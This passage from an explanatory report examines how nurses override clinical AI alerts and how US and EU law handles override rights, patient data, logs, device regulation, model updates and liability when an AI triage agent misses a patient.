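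Researchers could measure automation bias in nurses by showing them the same simulated patients with a correct alert, a wrong alert or no alert, and comparing their decisions. A hospital can run a simpler check, similar to the Dora study, by having a second nurse assess some patients without knowing whether the software flagged them.

The number of overrides is a poor measure of how often nurses accept false alarms or dismiss warranted alerts. The table shows three hypothetical ways of responding to the 114 alerts from the ward described earlier, of which 16 were warranted. The nurse in the middle column recognises 80% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 10% of the warranted alerts.

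| Of 114 alerts | Follows every alert | Examines each patient, then decides | Dismisses 70% without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Warranted alerts dismissed | 0 | about 2 | about 11 |
| False alarms followed | 98 | about 20 | about 29 |
| Share of overrides that were correct | none made | 98% | 86% |

A manager couldn't tell the careful nurse from the careless one by override rate alone. Even the careless nurse is right in 86% of her overrides, because most of the alerts are false. To tell them apart, the manager would have to check what happened to the patients whose alerts each nurse dismissed. Following every alert is the safest option in the table if it means a short visit, but if it means giving fluids or antibiotics, 98 patients get treatment they don't need.

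### What a nurse needs in order to override

Nurses can check an alert more quickly if it includes the reason. A nurse who reads "Breathing rate up from 16 to 24 since midnight" knows what to measure again, which she wouldn't know from "patient deteriorating." Suchi Saria, who directs a machine learning and healthcare laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, argues that tools should identify the specific signals behind each alert. Identifying them would have addressed Beebe's complaint but not Hart's, because an explanation leaves out any information the software didn't have.

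The nurse also needs authority to decline the recommendation, and someone to call who can order a different treatment. MeriTalk reports that Senator Edward Markey told a Senate hearing about nurses who can't override clinical software without permission. Requiring permission can be reasonable for a drug or a transfer. But the person who gives it has to be reachable within minutes, and should preferably come to the bedside instead of rereading the same score.

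Hospitals often find it harder to give nurses time to assess alerts than authority to disagree with them. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse and rapid response team member at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to assess every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser replied that care teams still make the decisions and that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its tools.

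If Mitchell's estimate is right, the alerts have a positive predictive value of about 50%, well above the 20% that Stanford measured for the Epic index. Some of the alerts he counts as false alarms may have led to visits that saved the patient. His complaint is still serious, because a warranted alert about one patient can harm another if it takes away the only nurse in the room. A duty to assess every patient protects against careless dismissals, provided the hospital supplies enough staff to do it.

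Fear of discipline can keep nurses from overriding an AI alert even when policy allows it. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* describes a Black Book Research survey of 202 nurses in August 2026, in which only 38% felt safe overriding AI. About half (51%) said performance reviews or coaching used data from AI systems, and 33% were less willing to report a near miss. The 38% could be off by about 7 percentage points even if the nurses were chosen at random, and TechTarget doesn't explain how Black Book chose them.

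The survey also suggests that surveillance makes the logs less accurate. Just over half of the nurses said they had changed when they documented care, or the order in which they gave it, to avoid negative flags, and 49% used workarounds to reduce alerts. A system like CONCERN, which uses the timing of nurses' notes as a sign of worry, would then be relying partly on timing that nurses had changed to avoid flags from another system.

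Someone should review the overrides, preferably starting with those in which the patient later deteriorated. In the example, the careful nurse has about 2 such cases and the careless one has about 11. The record needs to include the nurse's reason, in enough detail to distinguish "the patient looks well" from "the patient is ill but this treatment is wrong". If ten nurses override the same alert for the same reason, the hospital should check the alert first.

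### Override rights in law

The U.S. Congress' *Right to Override Act* (2025), a Senate bill that Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" the software's output. Employers would have to let health professionals override software "in a timely manner" when the professionals judge it appropriate for the patient. Employers would also have to train staff in when and how to override, and set up a committee that meets at least quarterly and has at least as many non-managers as managers. The bill would ban employers from firing staff for a permitted override or penalizing them in less obvious ways, such as with a heavier work schedule or a bad performance review. Fines could reach $76,987 per violation and ten times that for repeat violations. LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a tracking page, shows no progress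 since the bill's introduction.

The bill would not clearly have protected Hart. The software only flagged sepsis, and the order to give fluids came from a protocol and a colleague. A hospital could argue that he had disobeyed the charge nurse rather than overridden the software. Courts might reject that argument, but a law on overrides should cover instructions that staff give because of an alert.

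The bill also forbids employers from sharing override data about an identifiable professional, except when informing a patient about a care decision or in certain legal cases. This addresses the fear of surveillance, and the bill expressly allows employers to review how well the software performs. But a reviewer usually has to ask a nurse why she declined an alert, and on a night shift with three nurses, even a record without names could identify her. A sensible reading of the bill would let a small clinical team see the case but would keep the nurse's override history from the managers who set her pay.

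California came closer to enacting such a right. An April 2026 draft of Assembly Bill 2575 required a notice telling each direct care worker that she "is authorized to override the output" when she judges this appropriate for the patient, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026). A state licensing board's committee worried that the bill's ban on retaliation might shield staff from any professional accountability. Legislators then narrowed the ban to retaliation "based solely on" an override or on reliance on the software, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). They also added that workers must still meet the applicable standard of care.

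Hospitals, physicians' groups and health plans still opposed the bill in August. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) claims that it would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override software without review, and expose hospitals to liability if they used peer review or discipline to correct a clinician's error. The objection is partly right, since a hospital must be able to stop a nurse who repeatedly dismisses correct alerts without looking. But "unrestrained" is an overstatement, because the amendment kept the nurse's duty to meet the standard of care.

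Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that he considered the "solely based on" test impractical and thought the labor commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical care. The "solely" wording had answered an earlier objection, but it would also have weakened the protection for nurses, because an employer can nearly always find a second reason to discipline someone. A better version might send disputed overrides to a panel of clinicians and leave the labor commissioner to decide whether the punishment was retaliation.

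On the same day, Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1979, which protects a professional's "ability to exercise independent professional judgement". The California Hospital Association had complained that an obligation to "ensure" independent judgement was unenforceable, but its *Bill Tracker* lists the association as neutral on the amended bill. Holland & Knight's summary of the law mentions no ban on retaliation, so a nurse may be free to disagree with an alert but still fear retaliation for doing so.

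Another new California law, Senate Bill 947, may protect some nurses who override alerts. From July 2027, employers can't discipline or dismiss an employee based on software output alone, and a human must corroborate the decision with other evidence. A hospital therefore couldn't discipline a nurse just because a dashboard flagged her override rate. The law would give less protection to a nurse whose manager personally decided she should have followed the alert.

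### What nurses' organisations and hospitals want

National Nurses United, which includes the California Nurses Association, is the most critical of the large nursing organisations. It argues that AI produces false alarms, misses things that nurses would notice and has biases that worsen care for underserved patients. Mills Rodrigo (2026) notes in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* that the union doesn't rule out AI that helps its members. National Nurses United (2026) supported AB 2575 partly because the bill would have stopped developers and hospitals from scapegoating health workers who used an AI tool.

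The American Nurses Association is more hopeful about the technology, though it also wants nurses to help design it. *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026) is an interview with the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, the association's parent group. Goettl gives the example of a patient whose heart rate rises from 87 to 92 to 107 to 125 over six hours. An ordinary alarm may sound only at 125, while a model can combine the trend with the nurse's notes and an old diagnosis that the patient forgot to mention. Here the software has information the nurse lacks, so dismissing its alert because the patient looks well could be a mistake.

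In *Artificial Intelligence and Nursing Practice* (2026), Santelli, the executive director of the association's New York affiliate, advises nurses to question an AI output as they would question an order that seemed inappropriate. Santelli calls nurses the "last line of defense" and holds them "ultimately responsible" for their practice. National Nurses United puts more emphasis on the responsibility of those who build and buy the tools. Both can be right, because a nurse can be responsible for her own assessment while the hospital is responsible for the protocol and staffing. A hospital shouldn't rely on nurses to catch AI errors if they don't have time to examine the patient.

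Hospitals say that alerts help clinicians, who still make the final decision. The California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) lists deterioration alerts among the tools it says save lives, and the studies of RWJBarnabas, Kaiser and CONCERN give that claim some support. In its letter against AB 2575, the association wrote that clinicians "retain full oversight and responsibility". If hospitals want clinicians to carry full responsibility, they should be willing to protect a nurse who examines the patient, disagrees with the alert and records her reasons.

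Outside evaluations found Epic's original sepsis model substantially less accurate than marketed. Epic told Scientific American that studies in clinical settings had found better outcomes with its sepsis model, and that a second version performs better. Some hospitals now involve nurses earlier. At Mount Sinai in New York, a wound-care nurse proposed a tool that predicts which patients will develop bedsores, and she has helped make its use common by training colleagues. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, at first hired doctors but no nurses for his team. He now advises asking nurses first, and believing the nurse when a nurse and a doctor disagree.

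### AI Now's evidence on responsibility

Wells and Park wrote their November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre. In it, they warn that nurses lack guidance on responsibility for errors. According to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), Wells and Park held eight focus groups between April and June with 16 registered nurses from six states, and a workshop in September with about 60 nurses. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, and their names were replaced with pseudonyms to protect them.

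Such a study can uncover problems that are missing from a hospital's own figures, and nurses may speak more freely under a pseudonym. The researchers acknowledge that it can't show how common those problems are. Members of a union that campaigns against these tools may also have had worse experiences than other nurses, or be more willing to describe them.

The AI Now report's sentence about missing guidance cites a 2024 survey by National Nurses United and the Scientific American article about Hart and Beebe, not the focus groups. Citing both the report and that article as independent evidence of the problem would therefore count some of the same evidence twice.

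The hospital company HCA Healthcare disputes another of the report's findings, about who can overrule its scheduling software, Timpani. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom the researchers call Luke, said that nobody at his facility could change the schedules and that a team in Nashville controlled them. HCA answered that nurse leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patients' needs require it, and that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union aren't a reasonable measure of the tool's effects. Both accounts could be true if the leaders can change schedules but the staff don't know it. Nurses might also not know who can overrule a clinical alert, so a hospital should ask its night nurses whom they would call.

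## Rules on logs, human oversight and model updates

Streams was a phone app that alerted clinicians at the Royal Free hospitals in London when a patient's blood tests suggested acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, developed the app, and staff began using it in patient care in February 2017. Before that, the Royal Free had given the company identifiable records of about 1.6 million people without asking or telling them. The legal dispute that followed was largely about whether a hospital may use records it holds for treating patients to develop a product.

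The Court of Appeal sets out the facts in *Prismall v Google* (Sharp, Davies and Dingemans, 2024). In October 2015 the hospitals handed over five years of records, and a live feed added new ones until September 2017. The records covered admissions, test orders and results, and some included clinicians' free-text notes. DeepMind designed the app with made-up data and used real records to test whether it was safe and effective.

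The two sides disagreed about how many patients' records DeepMind used in those tests. Google's witness said 200 to 300, while the claimant's lawyers argued that it was all 1.6 million, citing a letter from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator. The judges didn't need to decide. Both figures could be right in a sense, if DeepMind loaded all the records into the test system but its testers opened only a few hundred.

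In July 2017 the ICO ruled that the Royal Free had broken data-protection law. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) lists several shortcomings, including failing to inform patients adequately. The ICO didn't fine the trust. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, it probably could not have, because a fine required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress. Instead, the trust signed an undertaking, which let Streams continue. The trust had to establish a proper legal basis for any future use of the data, according to the ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019).

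### Care and product development

Doctors in England can share a patient's record with colleagues who are treating her, because the law assumes that she agrees to sharing for her "direct care". A law firm that audited Streams for the trust concluded in 2018 that testing the app could also count as direct care. The National Data Guardian, who advises the government on the confidentiality of health records, disagreed.

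The trust's argument was reasonable for the live app, because a kidney alert compares today's blood test with earlier ones, so the hospital needs a patient's history ready before the patient arrives. The argument is much weaker for the tests, which took place before Streams was used to treat anyone. Many of the 1.6 million people may also have visited only once, for an X-ray.

Andrew Prismall, who had been a patient at the Royal Free, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of the whole group. He dropped his first claim, made under data-protection law, after the Supreme Court rejected a similar case in 2021, and then claimed misuse of private information. The High Court dismissed that claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in December 2024.

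Prismall lost because he sued on behalf of a group, and every member of that group needed a realistic claim. The judges therefore considered the weakest possible case: a patient who had visited once, for nothing sensitive, and had already described the visit on social media. That patient would probably lose, so the claim failed for everyone. The judges stressed that they were not deciding whether individual patients had valid claims, and both sides accepted that some might, if they were still in time to sue. But few people would pay for a lawsuit over one hospital record. 5 Essex Chambers' *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025) predicts that the ruling will end group claims of this kind, so a company that repeated the Royal Free's mistake would be at greater risk from the regulator than from patients' lawsuits.

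### Training on patients' calls in the United States

The American privacy law HIPAA lets a hospital use identifiable patient records for treatment, payment and "health care operations" without asking the patient. These operations include checking and improving the quality of the hospital's own care. A supplier that handles the records for the hospital is a "business associate", and its contract with the hospital limits what it may do with them.

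In the earlier example, the telephone agent should have transferred the woman with the sore calf to a nurse. The hospital can give her transcript to a nurse who phones her back, because that is treatment. It can also ask the supplier to study such calls and correct the agent's questions for the hospital's own patients, which is quality improvement. It is much less clear whether the supplier may use her identifiable transcript to train a model that it sells to 50 other hospitals.

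A contract generally can't let a supplier do anything with identifiable records that the hospital couldn't lawfully do itself. HIPAA makes an exception for the supplier's own "management and administration", and a supplier could argue that this includes improving its product. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) noted that the privacy rule doesn't define either word and that the government had published surprisingly little guidance on them. It also found a comment from the Department of Health and Human Services saying that suppliers should use identifiable records only for purposes named in the contract. A supplier whose contract doesn't mention model development would therefore take a serious risk by training on those records.

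Suppliers can avoid most of these rules by de-identifying the data. HHS's *May a HIO de-identify information and then use it* explains that removing the identifying details is itself a use of the record, so the supplier can do it only if the contract permits it. Once the data is properly de-identified, HIPAA no longer applies, and the supplier can use it for any purpose that other laws allow, which can include training models on millions of calls.

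HIPAA accepts two methods of de-identifying patient data. The supplier can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers and all dates more precise than a year, provided it doesn't know that what remains could identify someone. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Telephone calls are difficult to de-identify under the first method, because the list includes voice prints and because people mention their street or their daughter's job in passing. A transcript is easier to de-identify than a recording, but it keeps the speech software's errors.

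De-identified calls are also less useful for finding missed escalations, though the supplier can still learn from them how patients talk. To learn that the woman with the sore calf went to an emergency department three days later, somebody has to match her call to her hospital record, which is impossible once her name and dates are gone. The hospital should therefore match calls with outcomes before the supplier strips the identifiers from the combined record.

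HIPAA requires the hospital's contract with the supplier to state how the supplier may use patient records. The contract must also require the supplier to protect the records, report breaches, hold its subcontractors to the same limits and, where feasible, return or destroy identifiable records when the contract ends. It doesn't have to mention AI. A careful hospital would add terms on whether the supplier may train on its calls or pool them with other hospitals' calls, and on who matches the calls with outcomes. It should also ask what happens to a model trained on its patients' records when the contract ends, because deleting the records doesn't remove what the model has learned from them.

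### Recorded calls and state law

State laws can be stricter. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to its recording, and lets people sue for $5,000 per violation. It also bans most attempts to re-identify de-identified patient data, and requires contracts to sell or license such data to include the same ban.

In November 2025, Jose Saucedo filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital system in San Diego. He alleges that a clinic used an AI note-taking tool to record his appointment without his consent, and that his notes include a false statement that he agreed. If he is right about the notes, the hospital can't rely on its log to show that anyone consented, much as the Essex trust couldn't rely on its observation sheets.

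Consent to a recording may not cover everything the supplier does with it. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a claim by people who had phoned companies such as Verizon while Google's software listened to the calls and analysed them. The judge found it enough at that stage to allege that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its own models, whether or not it did so. The callers weren't patients, and the ruling didn't decide the case. But it gives suppliers of telephone agents a reason to make training on calls technically impossible when they don't have permission, and to have the agent disclose the training at the start of the call when they have it.

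### When an AI nurse is high-risk in Europe

Most duties in the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. A medical system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. Device law generally requires that assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so software that scores a patient's risk of deterioration would normally be high-risk. The Act also separately lists systems that triage emergency patients or sort emergency calls as high-risk.

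A telephone agent that only reminds people about appointments is unlikely to be high-risk, but one that asks about chest pain and decides whether a nurse needs to take the call probably is, whatever the supplier calls it, because a patient may go without treatment if it decides wrongly.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026 and 2027, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on July 27, 2026 and moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that the Act lists by use, such as emergency triage, and the later one to medical devices and other regulated products. A system on sale before its date is generally exempt until its developer significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.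 The 2028 date is not certain for medical devices, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move them to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would no longer apply to them directly.

### What the EU log must contain

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log has to help people identify risks, monitor the system in use and notice substantial changes to it. Under Article 19, the developer must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for logs controlled by the "deployer", here the hospital.

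The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features. Those logs must include who checked each match. No such minimum applies to medical alerts, so a log might well comply if it recorded a deterioration score and the time of the alert, but not who cleared it or whether anyone went to the bedside. On the Essex ward, which is outside the EU, the trust needed to know about the bedside visit.

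There is a similar gap for transferred calls. The hospital's telephone records may be the only evidence that nobody answered, but the telephone exchange isn't part of the AI system, so the Act doesn't clearly require the hospital to keep those records.

Six months is also short compared with how long investigations take. Henok Gebrsslasie died on the Coventry ward in 2021, and the jury at his inquest reached its conclusions in 2025. Laws on medical records may require a hospital to keep some of the evidence for longer, but an AI system's log isn't always part of a patient's record. Hospitals would be wise to preserve the full log whenever a patient dies or goes to intensive care unexpectedly, before anyone asks for it.

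### Human oversight under Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

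A nurse at an EU hospital would therefore have a firmer basis for overriding an alert than one in California, where the governor vetoed the override bill. Article 14 requires that she be able to disregard the alert, but it doesn't forbid her manager from criticising her for doing so or limit how many patients or screens she can oversee. The Act also leaves hospitals free to organise their own staff, so a hospital could give one nurse the training and authority to oversee 200 calls at once. An inspector who objected would have to argue that her oversight wasn't effective.

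Oversight is harder to define when the software sends no alert, because no nurse hears about those patients. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to detect malfunctions, which arguably means they need some way to check these cases, such as auditing a sample. The article doesn't mention audits, and courts may not decide for years whether it requires such checks. Article 26 requires hospitals to monitor a system according to the developer's instructions and to tell the developer about risks, so a developer could remove the doubt by including a monthly audit of unescalated cases in those instructions.

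### When alerting software is a medical device in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The guidance isn't binding, but developers who ignore it risk a dispute with the agency. To escape regulation under this exclusion, software must meet four criteria:

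| Criterion | An AI nurse that would probably fail it |
|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors | A chest patch that tracks breathing continuously |
| It works with ordinary medical information, such as a single blood pressure reading or laboratory result | The same patch |
| It supports a health professional's judgement with recommendations, without giving a specific diagnosis or instruction | An agent that advises patients directly |
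| The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and needn't rely mainly on it | A score that demands a response within minutes |

Most deterioration alerts are too time-critical to be exempt from FDA device regulation. The FDA reasons that a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check how the software reached its conclusion, and that automation bias gets worse under pressure. Its examples of devices include software that detects sepsis or stroke from a patient's record and sends an alarm, and software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to identify deterioration. The hourly readings in the second example also count as a pattern, whereas routine vital signs from separate checks usually don't.

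Replacing the alarm with a silent display, as CONCERN does, wouldn't clearly exempt a developer's software from regulation. The guidance gives an example that involves no alarm: software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from ordinary measurements can go unregulated, but the same software becomes a device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. The four criteria also don't depend on whether the software uses machine learning, so a simple score with fixed rules could be a device too.

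The legal position of telephone agents is less certain. The FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. An agent that suggests gentle walking for a sore calf seems to do that, while one that only books appointments doesn't. But the FDA says it will follow its existing policies on software for patients, and under some of those it chooses not to enforce the rules against products it considers low-risk. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that the guidance doesn't directly address medical chatbots. A supplier may therefore sell an agent that is legally a device without having shown the FDA how often it misses patients who need a nurse.

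Device regulation mainly covers the manufacturer. The FDA can ask for evidence that a score identifies deteriorating patients, but it doesn't choose who receives the alert at a particular hospital or make sure that a nurse is free to answer it.

### Approving changes in advance

A device manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for machine learning because developers may want to retrain a model several times a year. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

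The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that it covers all three main routes to market, and that some changes still require a new submission. The plan has three parts, which the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), an earlier version, describes in detail:

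- The description of modifications specifies each planned change and the performance expected after it.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks fixed in advance, and release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

Plans can cover both manual and automatic model updates. In either case, the test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. A model that works only at the hospitals where it was trained is then less likely to pass.

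The law also limits how much products can change over successive approvals. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change control plan, the new device must be substantially equivalent to the version the FDA originally authorised, before any changes under the plan. This prevents a competitor from basing its application on an updated model that the FDA never examined directly.

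### Lowering a telephone agent's threshold

Suppose the FDA has authorised an agent that phones adults after surgery and transfers them to a nurse when it estimates at least a 5% risk that they need one. Reviewers have found too many missed escalations, and the developer wants to lower the threshold to 3%. In this hypothetical example, 800 of every 100,000 patients called need a nurse:

| Per 100,000 calls | 5% threshold | 3% threshold |
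|---|---|---|
| Patients correctly escalated | 680 | 720 |
| Missed escalations | 120 | 80 |
| False alarms | 496 | 1,456 |
| All escalations | 1,176 | 2,176 |

The lower threshold catches 40 more patients but produces 960 more false alarms, or 24 for each additional patient caught. The hospital described earlier, which considered a miss as bad as 50 false alarms, would want the change. But the change nearly doubles the number of calls reaching nurses, so it could significantly affect safety, and without a plan the developer would probably need a new submission.

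A developer with foresight would have described the change in its original application. Its plan might allow a threshold between 2% and 5%, and up to two rounds of retraining a year on calls that nurses have labelled. The protocol could require the new version to catch at least 85% of the patients who need a nurse, both overall and in each of two groups, patients over 75 and those who speak English as a second language. It could also limit false alarms to 1.5% of all calls. The impact assessment would have to address the extra escalations. At 10 minutes each, 1,000 more would take about 167 hours of nurses' time, so the developer might promise to give hospitals a month's notice and let them delay the update until they have enough staff.

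Retraining can make the agent miss more patients, which lowering the threshold alone can't do, so the test needs to be large enough to detect a drop in sensitivity. If the retrained agent catches 45 of 50 patients who need a nurse, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 79%, well below the pass mark. If it catches 900 of 1,000, its sensitivity is very likely above 88%. Finding 1,000 such patients would take about 125,000 randomly chosen calls, so the developer would probably use clinicians playing patients for part of the test. A good plan states both the test size and the pass mark in advance.

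If the new version passes, the developer can release it and document the change. The plan doesn't permit releasing a version that fails. It also wouldn't cover raising the threshold to 8% in response to nurses' complaints about false alarms, because 8% is outside the range the FDA reviewed. It wouldn't cover using the agent to phone the parents of sick children either, because that would change the device's intended use. If the developer skipped the independent test, it would depart from the plan even if the new version turned out to be better.

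Hospitals can sometimes change a threshold without any of this. RWJBarnabas and Stanford chose different thresholds for the same Epic index. If the FDA authorises a product with an adjustable setting, a hospital that changes the setting within the permitted range is using the device, and the manufacturer hasn't modified it. The FDA has accepted the range, but nobody outside the hospital reviews the value the hospital chooses.

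The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn. If the developer specified a change and had it assessed before sale, the change doesn't count as a "substantial modification" and doesn't trigger a new assessment. A developer selling in both markets could probably use much of the same plan.

### Who has to read the logs

None of these laws requires a person to review every log. The AI Act requires developers and hospitals to keep logs and monitor the system, which they could do with automated checks and human review of a small sample. A developer may also choose to commit, in its change control plan, to having nurses label some calls for retraining.

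HIPAA's security rule requires hospitals and their suppliers to review records of system activity regularly. The rule's purpose is to protect information, for example by finding an employee who opened a neighbour's file. A reviewer could fully meet this requirement without noticing that the agent had failed to transfer a woman with a blood clot.

The FDA also requires hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. A missed escalation will be reported under this rule only if someone suspects the software. If a patient collapses at home four days after a seemingly uneventful call, the emergency department may not know that the agent phoned her, and the supplier may not hear about the collapse.

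A hospital can close this gap by requiring, in its contract with the supplier, random audits of calls the agent did not escalate and checks of those calls against later emergency visits. The contract should also name the person who receives the results and can suspend the agent, because a supplier that finds its own missed escalations has a commercial reason to call them harmless.

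## Who is answerable when an alert is missed

An audit can show that an AI nurse missed a patient, but the patient may have to sue before anyone pays for the harm. No American court appears to have ruled on an AI nurse's missed alert. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions on physical injuries from software, some of them outside medicine. Few involved AI, and judges didn't seem to treat it differently from ordinary software. Lawyers therefore have to argue from older cases about alarms, ordering systems and telephone nurses.

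The woman with the sore calf could bring such a case. Call her Ruth. On a Tuesday at 10:00, ten days after her hip replacement, the hospital's AI agent phones her and she mentions the pain. On Friday a blood clot travels from her leg to her lungs. She survives with permanent heart damage. The hospital's system could have failed her in four ways:

| What went wrong | Log entries that would help to prove it |
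|---|---|
| The agent hears about the calf and doesn't escalate | The recording and transcript, each model's output, the software version and the hospital's settings |
| The agent sends an alert that nobody receives | The time and destination, the delivery receipt or error message, and the staff rota |
| A nurse receives the alert and does nothing | The time she opened it, her other alerts and patients that hour, and her outgoing calls |
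| A nurse reviews the case and wrongly declines the alert | What her screen displayed, how long she had it open, whether she phoned Ruth, and her written reason |

### What Ruth has to prove

To win a negligence claim, Ruth must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused her injury. For a nurse, the standard is roughly what a competent nurse would have done in the same situation. Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, notes that a 2024 restatement of malpractice law, which courts can choose to follow, no longer treats common practice as a sufficient defence. Under that approach, a hospital that ignored an alert couldn't defend itself just by showing that other hospitals ignore them too.

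A hospital also has to answer for its employees' negligence at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The hospital can be negligent itself, for example by giving one nurse more alerts than she can handle.

Product liability applies to the maker of a product with a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings. Mello and Guha found that American courts have hesitated to treat software as a product, and that most states require a claimant to show that a reasonable, safer design was available. Federal law also blocks some state claims over devices that the FDA has authorised.

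Ruth can lose on causation even if everyone agrees that somebody made a mistake. She normally has to show that prompt treatment would more likely than not have prevented the harm. She can show this if treatment on Tuesday would have saved 70 of 100 such patients. If it would have saved only 40, all 100 could lose under a strict version of the rule, although 40 of them suffered avoidable harm. Some states let patients claim for the lost chance instead.

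### The agent doesn't escalate

In the closest decided case, *Shannon v. McNulty* (Superior Court of Pennsylvania, 1998), people made the mistakes. Sheena Shannon, who was more than five months pregnant, phoned her health plan's nurse line on three consecutive days with severe pain. On the first two days, the nurses told her to call her obstetrician again, although she had said she had already phoned him. On the third, one of the plan's doctors sent her to a hospital an hour away to have her back examined. She gave birth that night, and her son lived for two days.

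The trial judge dismissed the claim against the health plan, but the appeals court sent it back for trial, holding that a jury could find the plan liable for its nurses' negligence and for its own failure to oversee their advice. In *Jones v. Chicago HMO Ltd. of Illinois* (2000), the Illinois Supreme Court likewise held that a health plan can be liable for institutional negligence.

If a nurse had told Ruth to try gentle walking, the hospital could be vicariously liable. But the agent isn't an employee, so replacing the nurse with software may remove the easiest way to hold the hospital liable. Ruth's better argument comes from the other part of *Shannon*, under which an organisation offering medical advice by telephone must provide it with reasonable care. She would need to show that the hospital knew, or should have discovered, that its agent handled calf pain badly. She could prove that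 with test calls, complaints or an earlier missed patient.

She would have little case against any nurse, because no nurse knew about the call. Her case differs from that of Mr. Park, a hypothetical patient in Mello's training slides for nurses. Software checks his record every 15 minutes but sends no sepsis alert, partly because his vital signs were unusual to begin with, and he dies. Mello asks whether his nurse should have watched him more closely and what the hospital had told the nurse about the software's limits. A court could reasonably ask both questions about a nurse at the bedside.

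According to Mello and Guha, claimants suing a developer have to show how and why an error happened, so Ruth would have to prove more than that the agent made one. The speech software might have transcribed "calf" as "cough", or the model that evaluates symptoms might have classified calf pain as harmless. Comparing the transcript with the recording would reveal the first error but not the second.

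Ruth also needs to propose a safer design. JD Supra's *Leveraging risk management frameworks* quotes Mello and Guha's longer article on how hard this test is to apply to AI, since a claimant may be able to suggest only better training data or validation. Ruth could suggest a simpler change, such as a fixed rule that transfers every patient who reports calf pain after joint surgery. The developer would reply that the rule causes false alarms, and a jury would have to weigh those against the clots it catches.

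The developer might also argue that its agent misses fewer patients than human nurses do. Mello leaves open whether that argument would protect the developer. A lower average miss rate is relevant, but it doesn't explain why the agent failed to respond to a well-known warning sign.

### The alert never arrives

In the second version, the agent escalates at 10:04 but its message doesn't reach a nurse. A nurse isn't negligent for failing to answer an alert she never received, unless setting up or watching the alert system was her job. But without a delivery record, staff may disagree about what happened. An alert from the Maryland Department of Health describes a patient whose heart monitor was watched from another unit. Staff responded late to a crisis alarm, and afterwards disagreed about whether the monitor technician had notified the patient's floor.

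Ruth's claim against the hospital would be that a competent hospital tests its alert line and has a backup. The developer may share the blame, as Cerner could in *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation*, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit decided in 2022. A surgeon in Virginia had ordered continuous oxygen monitoring for a 25-year-old man with sleep apnoea after gall-bladder surgery. She entered the order at 4:34 p.m., and Cerner's order screen displayed that as the start time. But one of her menu choices triggered a default start of 10:00 the next morning, a time the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy. The later time appeared only in a list of 30 orders, which she could approve without reading each one.

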